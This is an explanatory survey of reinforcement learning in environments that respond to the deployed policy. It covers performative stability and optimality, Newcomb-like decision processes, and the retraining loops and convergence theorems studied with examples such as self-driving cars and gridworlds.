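# Reinforcement learning when the environment depends on the deployed policy: performative and Newcomb-like decision processes

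## Environments that respond to the deployed policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The standard theory assumes that the agent's environment responds only to what the agent does, not to what it would have done in other circumstances. This assumption is safe for a robot arm stacking blocks, but poor for a self-driving car among people who have learned how the car drives.

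*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives roughly this example. An engineer wants to know whether a self-driving car should drive carefully. Each day the car picks at random between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips, and the engineer reasonably concludes that the car should always drive carefully. The company then deploys a large fleet of always-careful cars. Other drivers read about the cars or meet a few and learn that they rarely take risks, so they cut in and stop giving way. Trips now take much longer than in the experiment, and part of the safety gain disappears. The experiment missed these effects because other drivers didn't yet expect the car to be careful.

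Whether real drivers behave like this is less clear than the story suggests. In a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, participants in China and South Korea reported a stronger intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers, but the survey did not observe how they drove. For *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) made a Cadillac look like a self-driving car and drove it on Maryland highways in 2019. People stared at it and took photographs, but they did not tailgate it significantly more (12% of following drivers, against 11% when the car looked ordinary), and cut-ins showed no significant difference either. However, hardly any drivers on those roads had encountered a self-driving car before, so they had no familiar policy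 to exploit, and the researchers acknowledge that drivers may adapt as such cars become common.

There are signs that some drivers have learned to take advantage of driverless cars. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver explains that she goes first at stop signs, whether or not she has the right of way, because she knows that a Waymo (a driverless taxi from Google's parent company, Alphabet) will stop. Waymo has also changed how its cars drive. A product director told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. The director did not quite say that other drivers were taking advantage of the cars. These reports are thin evidence for the size of the effect, but they are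 enough to make it worth modelling.

### What the ordinary model leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (for the car, its position, its speed and who is nearby) and a set of actions (brake, wait, pull out). Two functions describe the environment. The transition function P(s' | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s', and the reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking that action in that state. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy may put all its probability on one action, or it may randomize.

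A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest possible value. Many learning methods do this using the action value q, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards.

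This model can represent other drivers as long as they respond to what they see. If the car brakes and the driver behind it brakes in response, P can include that reaction. But another driver might pull out because this make of car always brakes when someone does. That driver is responding to a probability, π(brake | someone pulls out), before the car has braked. The model cannot represent this response because neither P nor r takes π as an argument.

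### A value with two arguments

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models the environment as a function of the deployed policy. When the agent deploys π, the rewards become r_π and the transition probabilities become P_π, while the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. The result is the induced environment, M(π). The "deployed policy" here means the rule itself, including all its probabilities, rather than the action drawn from it.

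In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction "performative" when it helps to bring about the outcome. For example, a bank that estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Mandal and colleagues extended this idea to agents that take many actions in sequence, where the policy can change both the reward for an action and the state it leads to. Recommendation systems are a common example. Their users also respond to how they work, as when a viewer who wants to watch one cat video holds back because it would affect tomorrow's recommendations.

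Once the environment depends on the policy, "the value of a policy" becomes ambiguous, because a policy now does two jobs. It selects actions, and it induces an environment. One can perfectly well ask how the actions of one policy would fare in the environment that another policy induced. So the value needs two arguments:

V(π; π') = the expected discounted reward from acting by π in the environment induced by π'.

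In the careful car example, the engineer wanted V(careful; careful), but the experiment measured, at best, V(careful; coin flip), the reward from careful actions among drivers accustomed to a car that is careful half the time. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which P_π and r_π are the same for every π. In that case the two values would be equal, because the second argument of V has no effect.

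When it does have an effect, there are two ways to say what a good policy is. Start with V(π; π), the performative value, which is what a policy earns in the environment it induces. A policy is *performatively optimal* if no policy has a higher performative value:

π maximizes V(π; π).

A policy is *performatively stable* if it is a best choice in the environment it induces, while that environment stays fixed:

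V(π; π) ≥ V(π'; π) for every policy π'.

The two definitions part over the treatment of rivals. Under optimality, each rival brings its own environment with it. Under stability, all the rivals have to compete in M(π), the environment that π made, and Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, is explicit that a rival there gets none of its own performative effect. This may sound like a strange handicap to impose. Its appeal is practical: a developer who deploys a stable policy, gathers fresh data and retrains on them can get the same policy back. (Whether retraining arrives at such a policy in the first place is a separate matter, and it needs assumptions.)

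Neither property implies the other. Mandal and colleagues show this with an environment of one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent plays a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, for some positive ε below 1/4. Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so an agent that took the payoffs as given would drop a altogether. At θ = 0 the two actions tie, and always playing b is stable, at 1/2 per step. But an agent that plays a a quarter of the time averages

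(1/4)(1/2 − ε/4) + (3/4)(1/2 + ε/4) = 1/2 + ε/8,

which is more. Every play of a is a small sacrifice that raises what b pays. The gain in this case is slight, less than 1/32 per step, and a developer might reasonably not bother.

Neither definition explains why the environment responds as it does. Game theory could explain the response as part of a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower who sees it chooses the reply that serves the follower best. The car company could be the leader and the other drivers the followers. Bell and colleagues think that human drivers fit this description badly, since most people don't reason rationally about small chances of a crash, and they work from a simplified picture of how the car behaves. Mandal and colleagues also don't assume a follower with a utility function. The environment may therefore respond in any way, even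 a foolish one, but somebody has to measure or assume the response.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Bell and colleagues arrived at nearly the same model from philosophy. Their Newcomb-like decision process is a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions may also depend directly on the agent's policy. The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box.

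In Bell and colleagues' version there is a single state and the sums are smaller. The transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box, when full, is worth 10. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor responds to that probability, and the opaque box is full with probability p. It follows that

- one-boxing earns 10p on average;
- two-boxing earns 5 + 10p on average.

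They set the discount factor to zero here, so a policy's value is just the expected reward of a single round.

Now separate the two jobs. Let p be the probability with which the agent actually takes one box, and p' the probability to which the predictor responded. Then

V(p; p') = p · 10p' + (1 − p)(5 + 10p') = 10p' + 5(1 − p).

The formula comes apart into a piece that contains only the prediction and a piece that contains only the act. For the policies that don't randomize it gives these values:

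| Acting policy | Environment induced by one-boxing (p' = 1) | Environment induced by two-boxing (p' = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (p = 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing (p = 0) | 15 | 5 |

We find the stable policies by holding p' fixed and choosing the best p. Only the term 5(1 − p) then depends on p, and it is largest at p = 0 for every p'. Two-boxing is therefore the only stable policy. In the table, each entry in the lower row is 5 more than the entry above it.

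To find the optimal policy, let p' move along with p. The performative value is

V(p; p) = 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p,

and this is largest at p = 1. Each extra bit of probability on one-boxing gives up 5 through the act and brings in 10 through the prediction. So the optimal policy always takes one box and earns 10. The stable policy always takes two and earns 5. Where Mandal and colleagues' example had a gap of a few percent, here the optimal policy earns twice as much. The optimal policy is also about as far from stable as it could be, since in the environment that it induces the other action would pay 15.

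When the environment depends on the deployed policy, the Bellman optimality equation, one of the main tools of ordinary reinforcement learning, can break down. The equation holds that, under an optimal policy, the value of a state equals the highest action value available in it, so a learner can find an optimal policy by choosing the best action in each state. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy is worth 10, but the highest action value under that policy is 15. An agent that changes its policy to take the higher-valued action gets only 5, because the environment responds to the new policy.

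Bell and colleagues point out that the careful car is in the same position. Two-boxing corresponds to driving carefully, which lets others cut the car off at no risk to themselves. If other drivers' expectations are held fixed, driving carefully raises the car's payoff by 5, but being known for it lowers the payoff by 10.

The predictor's accuracy affects which policy is optimal but not which is stable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has an accuracy α, from 0.5 (a pure guess) to 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing, so one-boxing was optimal at any accuracy above 0.55. The tested agent found the optimal policy both above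 and below this threshold. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.75, because the sure box is worth half as much as the uncertain one instead of a tenth. Two-boxing remains the only stable policy even when the predictor is perfect, because with the prediction fixed, taking the second box still adds its full value.

All of this depends on the predictor reading the policy. In most versions of the puzzle, as Bell and colleagues note, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot fool it by randomizing. If that accuracy is 90%, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 1 = 6. These averages depend only on the action, so an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, since a program can choose its actions pseudo-randomly while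 anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

### Before the act or after deployment

The examples used to explain the two frameworks differ in timing. In performative reinforcement learning, a company deploys a policy, and the rewards change afterwards as a population of drivers, borrowers or viewers adapts to it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has made its prediction and filled the boxes before the agent chooses, which can make it seem as though the choice would have to affect the past.

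*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) stresses that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It might base its prediction on a participant's height, weight and head size, or on something about the participant's brain. Predicting a program is easier because the policy exists as code before the agent acts. A predictor that cannot extract the exact probabilities from the code can still estimate them by running it many times and counting how often it takes each action.

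The performative and Newcomb-like stories share the same order of events. The policy comes first, the environment forms in response to it, and the agent then draws an action from the policy and collects a reward. In the performative story, the environment responds after deployment but before the actions whose rewards the performative value counts. The definition of V(π; π') requires this order and a map that always takes the same policy to the same environment. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly require, in their own setting, that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same distribution of data. Given such a map, the definition needs no time variable, and a population that adapts and a predictor that reads code can lead to the same table of numbers.

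The two literatures have nevertheless had little contact. Mandal and colleagues remark that hardly anyone had studied the subject and mention Bell and colleagues as a possible exception. They then set that work aside because, they say, its environment depends non-deterministically on the policy and so gives no notion of equilibrium. This seems too hasty, because the chance element in Newcomb's problem is whether the box is full, and after averaging over it, 10p and 5 + 10p are ordinary functions of p. Two-boxing is then an equilibrium in exactly Mandal and colleagues' sense. Bell and colleagues also have their own equilibrium condition, ratifiability, which concerns the actions a policy uses. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, by contrast, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) credit Bell and colleagues with being the first to propose a setting of this kind.

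Real populations take time to respond, so the environment also reflects earlier policies. Basu and colleagues describe a bank whose loan approval rate affects how much capital people have, and hence their credit scores. Each period's average score is a weighted average of the previous score, with weight 1 − β, and a level that depends on the approval rate, with weight β. With β = 0.5 and a steady approval rate, the gap between the score and that level halves every period. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case, in which the next environment depends on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. If the dependence on the previous environment is weak enough, keeping one policy in place leads to the same limiting environment from any starting point. The paper defines a policy's performative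 value in that limit. This recovers the simpler model in which the environment depends only on the deployed policy, but it leaves out the rewards earned before the environment settles.

The rewards an agent earns while the environment is still adjusting to its policy can matter. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is slow and fills the box according to the agent's policy in the previous round. An agent that has always taken one box and switches permanently to taking both gets 15 in the next round and 5 in every round after that. If it had kept taking one box, it would have got 10 every round. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying is worth 100 and switching is worth 15 + 45 = 60. At γ = 0.3, staying is worth about 14.3 and switching about 17.1. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, so an agent with a lower γ would increase its own discounted return by abandoning the policy with the highest performative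 value.

A committed two-boxer never collects the 15 if the predictor responds to the current policy. The definition of stability uses this payoff, V(0; 1) in the table, for comparison, but an agent can get it only by having one policy when the prediction is made and another when choosing boxes. If a population responds slowly, an agent can collect the 15 for as long as the old expectations last. The engineer's careful days were an example of this temporary gain.

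## The case for a stable policy reached by retraining

A developer can observe only the environment that the deployed policy induces, so they can't know how people would react to a different policy until someone deploys it. Repeated retraining works within this limit. The developer records data from the current environment, finds the best policy for that environment, deploys it, and repeats the process. If the process converges, the resulting policy is performatively stable.

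The idea comes from performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues observe that practitioners constantly retrain their models and tend to see this as repeatedly catching up with shifting data. They propose seeing retraining as a way to reach an equilibrium, at which the developer can stop retraining.

Their example is a biased coin. A forecaster sees a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and announces 1/2 + θX as the chance of heads. The true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the coin moves towards the forecast with strength ε. A forecaster who deployed θ_t and then fits the resulting flips gets

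θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t.

With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and a start at θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, converging to μ/(1 − ε), about 0.267. Each round reduces the remaining error to a quarter of its previous size. At this limit, the announced chances match the frequencies they help to produce. The forecaster can reach it without knowing ε or that the coin responds to the forecast.

The performatively optimal forecast, which minimizes squared error, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. When X = +1, the forecaster announces a 90% chance of heads for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. This exaggeration lowers the error because it makes the coin easier to predict. The stable model has a slightly higher expected error (0.179 against 0.170), but anyone who wants honest forecasts may well prefer it.

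For policies, too, retraining divides the problem into rounds in which the environment stays fixed, so standard methods apply within each round. The alternative is to learn how people respond to different policies, which means deploying policies partly to see the reaction. Finding the best policy this way can also be computationally hard. Mandal and colleagues cite a result that, in stochastic games, finding the best strategy for a leader to commit to is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

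These arguments apply only if retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and a small change in the model shifts the data only a little. If any of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks the required curvature because its objective is linear when written in suitable variables, so Mandal and colleagues had to add curvature to the objective.

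### Occupancy measures and the penalty

The policy's probabilities are the wrong variables for proving that a stable policy exists. The usual fixed-point theorems need the average of two best replies to be a best reply as well, and averaging probabilities can violate this. Suppose two routes lead to the same goal and are equally good. One policy takes the left route but would drive badly on the right one, and another does the reverse. Both are optimal, since neither ever reaches the road on which it drives badly. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that takes each route half the time and often drives badly on both, so it is not a best reply.

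Mandal and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. If we average the visits of the two drivers, half of them are good driving on the left and half are good driving on the right. The entries of d add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the policy is easy to recover: π(a | s) is d(s, a) divided by the total for state s. (In states with no visits, it picks an action uniformly at random.)

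In a fixed environment, finding the best policy is now a linear program. It maximizes

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

over all nonnegative d that satisfy, for every state s,

Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s', a'} d(s', a') P(s | s', a').

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The constraint requires that every visit to a state come from starting there or from a transition into it. An occupancy measure is stable if it solves this program for the rewards and transitions that it induces.

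A stable solution may not exist if the environment responds abruptly to the policy. Mandal describes an action that leads to reward slightly more often than the others while the policy gives it a probability below 1/2, and slightly less often once the probability reaches 1/2. The best reply is to take this action always in the first case and never in the second, so no policy is a best reply to itself.

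The sensitivity assumption excludes such jumps. For any two occupancy measures d and d', it requires

‖r_d − r_d'‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d'‖ and ‖P_d − P_d'‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d'‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Under this assumption Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable occupancy measure exists.

Retraining may still miss it. The best solution of a linear program generally sits at a corner of the feasible set, and a tiny change in the rewards can send it to a different corner. So Mandal and colleagues subtract a quadratic penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², which favours spreading visits over many state-action pairs and makes the best reply change gradually. Each round then has three steps:

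1. Deploy the policy π_t that corresponds to d_t.
2. Observe the new rewards r_t and transitions P_t.
3. Maximize Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖² over the occupancy measures that are possible under P_t, and call the solution d_{t+1}.

### Retraining in the two-action example

In Mandal and colleagues' two-action example, action a gives reward 1/2 − εθ and action b gives 1/2 + εθ when the policy plays a with probability θ. The performatively optimal policy has θ = 1/4, which maximizes the average reward per step, 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), at 1/2 + ε/8. Retraining without a penalty instead reaches the stable policy, which always plays b, within one round. It stays there if the learner keeps its current policy in a tie.

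With a penalty the loop becomes more interesting. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the occupancy measure is just the pair (θ, 1 − θ). Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives the best reply to θ_t:

θ_{t+1} = 1/2 − (ε/λ)θ_t, or 0 if this is negative.

For λ = 2ε and a start at 1/2, the sequence is 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16, 11/32, and so on, converging to 1/3. For λ = ε/4 and a start at 0, it alternates between 0 and 1/2 forever. When the policy always plays b, the rewards are equal, so the penalty moves the policy to a coin flip. Under the coin flip, b's reward is higher by ε, and the penalty is too weak to keep the policy from returning to b. In this example, the loop converges from every starting point exactly when λ is larger than ε.

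### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Mandal and colleagues' first theorem gives a sufficient penalty for any finite environment. Let S be the number of states. If

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)^4,

then retraining converges to a stable occupancy measure d_S of the penalized problem. Call the right-hand side divided by λ the contraction factor μ, which is below 1. Then d_t is within δ of d_S for every round

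t ≥ 2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ))) / (1 − μ).

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty twice the threshold, 31 rounds are enough for δ = 0.01, and 49 are enough for δ = 0.0001.

The proof had to differ from the one for prediction, where the set of candidate models stays the same and only the data change. In reinforcement learning, the feasible set also changes, because the flow constraint contains P_t. Once other drivers start cutting in, last month's occupancy measure may be impossible to achieve with any policy. The solutions of two successive rounds are then optimal over different sets, which makes them hard to compare.

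Mandal and colleagues avoid this by solving the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier h(s) to each state's flow constraint and minimizes over the multipliers. The multipliers can be any S real numbers in every round, so the feasible set no longer changes. The rewards and transitions now appear only in the objective.

The argument then has three links. The dual function is strongly convex, with curvature A(1 − γ)²/λ for A actions, so a small change in its slope moves the best prices only a little. The slope could still react violently to a change in P if the prices were huge, but the best prices never have a length above 3S/(1 − γ)². Finally, the quadratic penalty gives a simple formula for getting back from prices to occupancies:

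d(s, a) = [r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) h(s')] / λ.

Together, these steps imply that each round multiplies the distance to d_S by at most μ. The threshold contains the fourth power of 1 − γ because the curvature and the bound on the dual variables each contribute two powers.

The formula comes from setting a derivative to zero, with no multiplier for the requirement that d be nonnegative. This omission is harmless when the best reply uses every action in every state, but a best reply can leave actions out even under a strong penalty. The later proof in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) includes this multiplier.

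The threshold is also very loose. In the two-action example with γ = 0, it is 24ε, although any penalty above ε is enough. With γ = 0.9, the theorem requires 240,000 times the penalty that the example needs. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the threshold is almost two million, while the total reward cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. A penalty that large would leave the rewards with almost no influence on the policy. The theorem is therefore better read as showing that some penalty always works than as a guide to choosing one.

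A developer would need to know ε_r and ε_p to apply the threshold, and Mandal concedes that sensitivity assumptions are hard to verify. The retraining loop can run without a model of the response, which only the guarantee needs. In practice, a developer would presumably raise λ until retraining stops changing the policy. But the penalty pulls the stable policy away from the one that the rewards alone would favour. Mandal and colleagues bound both this bias and the stable policy's shortfall from the performatively optimal policy, and both bounds go to zero as the sensitivities do.

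### Smaller steps and limited data

Solving the whole problem every round may be more than a developer wants to do. In the gradient version, the learner takes one step uphill and then moves to the nearest occupancy measure that is possible under the current transitions:

d_{t+1} = the feasible point closest to (1 − ηλ)d_t + ηr_t,

where η is the step size. Theorem 2 proves that this converges for η = 1/λ, under conditions on λ and the sensitivities.

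At that step size, though, the old d_t drops out of the formula, and the new occupancy measure is the feasible point closest to r_t/λ. This point also solves the full problem, because the penalized objective equals −(λ/2)‖d − r_t/λ‖² plus a constant. Theorem 2 therefore gives a second set of conditions for the original loop. The penalty can be much smaller for long horizons, because the threshold contains (1 − γ)² instead of (1 − γ)⁴. But the transitions must barely respond to the deployed policy. With ten states and γ = 0.9, ε_p has to stay below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, whatever the penalty.

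So far the learner has seen the new environment in full, but real logs contain only what the deployed policy did. If a car never pulls out into a gap, a learner can't tell from its logs whether pulling out is now the better choice. Theorem 3 therefore adds an overlap assumption. The best policy for the new environment may visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy does, so the deployed policy doesn't need to cover pairs that the best policy never visits.

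The learner then reweights the logged data to estimate the objective and its constraints together, and solves for both the occupancies and the prices. Theorem 3 guarantees convergence to within δ with high probability, for twice the penalty of Theorem 1 and, ignoring logarithms, a number of samples per round proportional to

A²B² / (δ⁴(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)²).

Halving δ takes sixteen times as much data. Overlap is the more worrying requirement, because ordinary retraining tends to drop all actions that look inferior and then stop collecting data on them. The penalty should help, since it makes the policy spread its visits across states and actions.

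### The gridworld experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested the loop on a grid in which several agents jointly steer one actor to a goal. The principal, which is the learner, proposes a direction for each move, and the followers can override it by majority. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a worse kind, and 0.5 for a dangerous one, while reaching the goal earns 1. A follower loses 0.05 each time it intervenes. The followers' maps also show the wrong type for some cells, so they sometimes intervene for no good reason.

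The followers make the environment performative. After each deployment, they estimate how well each of their actions would do against the principal's new policy, average these estimates, and choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate). The number β sets how sharply they respond. With β = 10, followers intervene about 62% of the time if intervening looks better by 0.05, and about 38% of the time if it looks worse by 0.05. With β = 200, they almost always intervene in the first case and almost never in the second.

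All runs used γ = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds. With λ fixed at 1, retraining failed to converge when β was 200. With β fixed at 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and faster for larger λ. The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern appeared at penalties far below those the theory requires. Mandal and Radanović later proved a bound on the sensitivities for a single follower of this kind, and that bound grows in proportion to β.

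The gradient version converged for small step sizes, fastest near 1/λ, and diverged for large ones. When the principal had to learn from sampled trajectories, it only got near a stable policy, and more trajectories brought it nearer. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories per round, the reweighting method did better than estimating the rewards and transitions and then solving the problem with those estimates.

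These experiments are good evidence that the retraining loop can settle in an environment with other agents, but they give no evidence that the policy it settles on is a good one. The plots track how far the occupancy measure moves between rounds and, for the gradient version, how far it falls short of the best reply to the current environment. Mandal and colleagues did not compare the stable policy with the performatively optimal one. The followers also respond only to the current policy and by a fixed rule, which makes settling easier than it would be with most human populations.

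### Slow responses, large problems and several learners

If a developer retrains before a slow population has finished adjusting, the new policy fits temporary behavior. Rank and colleagues compare three ways of handling this. The first is to retrain every round. The second, delayed retraining, keeps each policy in place for k rounds and then trains only on data from the last one. The third is their own method, mixed delayed retraining, which also waits but uses data from the earlier rounds too, giving more weight to recent ones.

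Waiting between retrainings reduces the number of retrainings but takes more time. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9, a target distance of 0.01 and an environment that depends strongly on its own past (a coefficient of 0.9, where 1 would mean that it never settles). By Rank and colleagues' bounds, retraining every round takes up to 164 retrainings, while delayed retraining takes 8. But if the environment moves by at most 1 per round and responds to the policy with a coefficient of 0.1, each of those 8 retrainings comes after 66 rounds of waiting, or 528 rounds in all. Which is better depends on whether computation or time is scarcer. When the environment responds only weakly to the policy, delayed retraining also needs a smaller penalty.

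In a version of the gridworld where followers adapt gradually, the mixed method settled fastest, whether they adapted quickly or slowly. It drew about 30%, 33% and 37% of its data from three successive rounds, so even the oldest data were useful. Rank and colleagues measured how far each run was from its own final policies, so the result again concerns speed, not reward.

The thresholds above grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for problems with millions of states. Mandal and Radanović replace the table of states with D features for each state-action pair and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in these features. Their bounds depend on D instead of the number of states. For small problems, the required penalty is also lower than in the 2023 theorem, by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³. But their theorem limits how sensitive the transitions may be, and it does not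 apply above that limit, even with a larger penalty. The limit is harder to meet when m followers coordinate their response, because Mandal and Radanović's bound on the sensitivities grows exponentially in m.

Several learners may also share an environment that responds to all of them. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study games in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing its own policy. They define a performatively stable equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its policy while the environment and the other players stay as they are. Such an equilibrium always exists under a sensitivity assumption. It is also an approximate Nash equilibrium of the full game, in which changing a policy changes the environment too, and the approximation improves as the sensitivity falls. The researchers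 prove that retraining converges, but only for games where the players' actions don't affect the transitions. For gradient methods, most of their guarantees are that the policies come close to equilibrium in some round, not necessarily the last.

Logs may also contain false data, such as fake clicks. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) assume an adversary can replace a fixed fraction of the data points with arbitrary values. A single extreme value can shift an ordinary average by any amount, so they use a robust estimate of the average gradient in each round of retraining.

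*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies models whose data shift partly because of the deployed model and partly because of outside events. Retraining on the latest data keeps up with mild outside shifts but not with unpredictable ones. A developer who sees a policy drift from round to round may not be able to tell from the logs alone whether retraining is failing to converge or outside events are shifting the data.

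Even when the retraining loop converges, it is easy to be overconfident about where it will settle. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) constructs confidence intervals for the stable point of a prediction problem. In its synthetic experiment, an interval that was valid for the best model on one round's data was not necessarily valid for the stable point. The usual error bars apply to the current round, and the stable point may be several rounds away.

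### Retraining without a sensitivity bound

Much of the 2026 work tries to weaken the sensitivity assumption. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can converge despite strong performative effects, as long as the outcomes also contain a small part that doesn't depend on the model and the developer regularizes or normalizes suitably. In the coin example this part is μ. The paper also shows that, for a least-squares problem, the strength of the feedback can be calculated from two consecutive updates. In the coin example, the forecaster's first values were 0, 0.2 and 0.25. The second step was a quarter of the first, so ε = 0.25. The same numbers give both the stable point and the performative optimum of 0.4. A forecaster who knows that each update is a linear function of the last already has a small model of the response, and can use it to choose the optimum instead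 of the stable point.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption entirely, but their solution is a mixture of models instead of a single model. They treat retraining as "follow the leader", a classical rule that picks the model that would have done best on all the data so far. The developer keeps every model this produces and deploys one at random. This mixture is approximately stable on average, however the data change in response to deployment.

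Pooling old data ends the cycling in the two-action example. With λ = ε/4, retraining on the latest round alternated between 0 and 1/2, skipping the stable policy at 1/10. If the learner instead responds to the average of all rounds so far, the sequence is 0, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 1/10, and it stays at 1/10 from then on.

Mandal carried the idea over to reinforcement learning and found that only part of it holds there. Suppose an actor must pass two checkpoints. At both, the same one of two actions is safe and the other is fatal, and the environment makes safe whichever action leaves the deployed policy worse off. No policy can do better than flipping a coin at each checkpoint, which gets the actor through a quarter of the time. But in every environment, either the policy that always picks the first action or the policy that always picks the second is certain to succeed. Against any mixture of policies,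 one of these two therefore succeeds at least half the time, so no mixture is stable.

Local stability can still be reached. It weighs possible improvements by how often the deployed policy visits each state, not by how often the rival policy would. In the checkpoint example, a policy that flips a coin gains nothing on average by changing its choice at just one checkpoint. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reaches local stability for any response, even a discontinuous one. But for ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees getting within 0.1, on a scale that runs up to 10, only after almost seven million deployments. The solution is then a random choice among all the policies deployed. Mandal lists finding smaller mixtures as an open problem.

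For full stability, Mandal requires the transition probabilities to stay within ε_P of some fixed reference, though within that range they can change in any way, even abruptly. A mixture can then come within γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of stability. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 900ε_P, which is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.011. A learner with a limited number of trajectories cannot avoid some gap of this kind, although the minimum gap that Mandal proves is smaller than this bound.

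The mixtures also rely on the assumption that the environment responds to the single policy the developer draws at the start of each episode, not to the odds of drawing it. This is plausible for drivers who meet one version of a car at a time. A predictor that could read the code for the draw would respond to the odds instead, and Mandal's guarantees do not cover that case.

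## What value-based learners reach when a predictor reads the policy

Bell and colleagues ask where ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms end up when a predictor responds to the policy's action probabilities. Unlike a developer who retrains in rounds, their learner updates its estimates after every action, so the policy and the environment keep changing together. The algorithm does not represent the effect of one on the other.

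Bell and colleagues find that if a value-based learner's policy settles, it settles on a *ratifiable* policy, roughly one that an agent already following it would have no reason to change. They don't recommend the resulting behaviour, which they call "not always desirable". In Newcomb's problem, it means taking both boxes. They study value-based methods anyway because these are already well developed, while methods for Newcomb-like problems would have to be built from scratch. They also expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on what the car does, not on its policy.

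### The process and the learners

Bell and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. The transition function T(s, a, π) and the reward function R(s, a, s', π) of a Newcomb-like decision process are defined even for actions that π never takes, so one can ask what an unused action would have earned. The process is continuous if T and R change without jumps as the probabilities in π change. When there is only one state, as in all the examples below, Bell and colleagues call the process a bandit and normally set γ to zero.

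The learner does not know the true action values q. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s', it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target.

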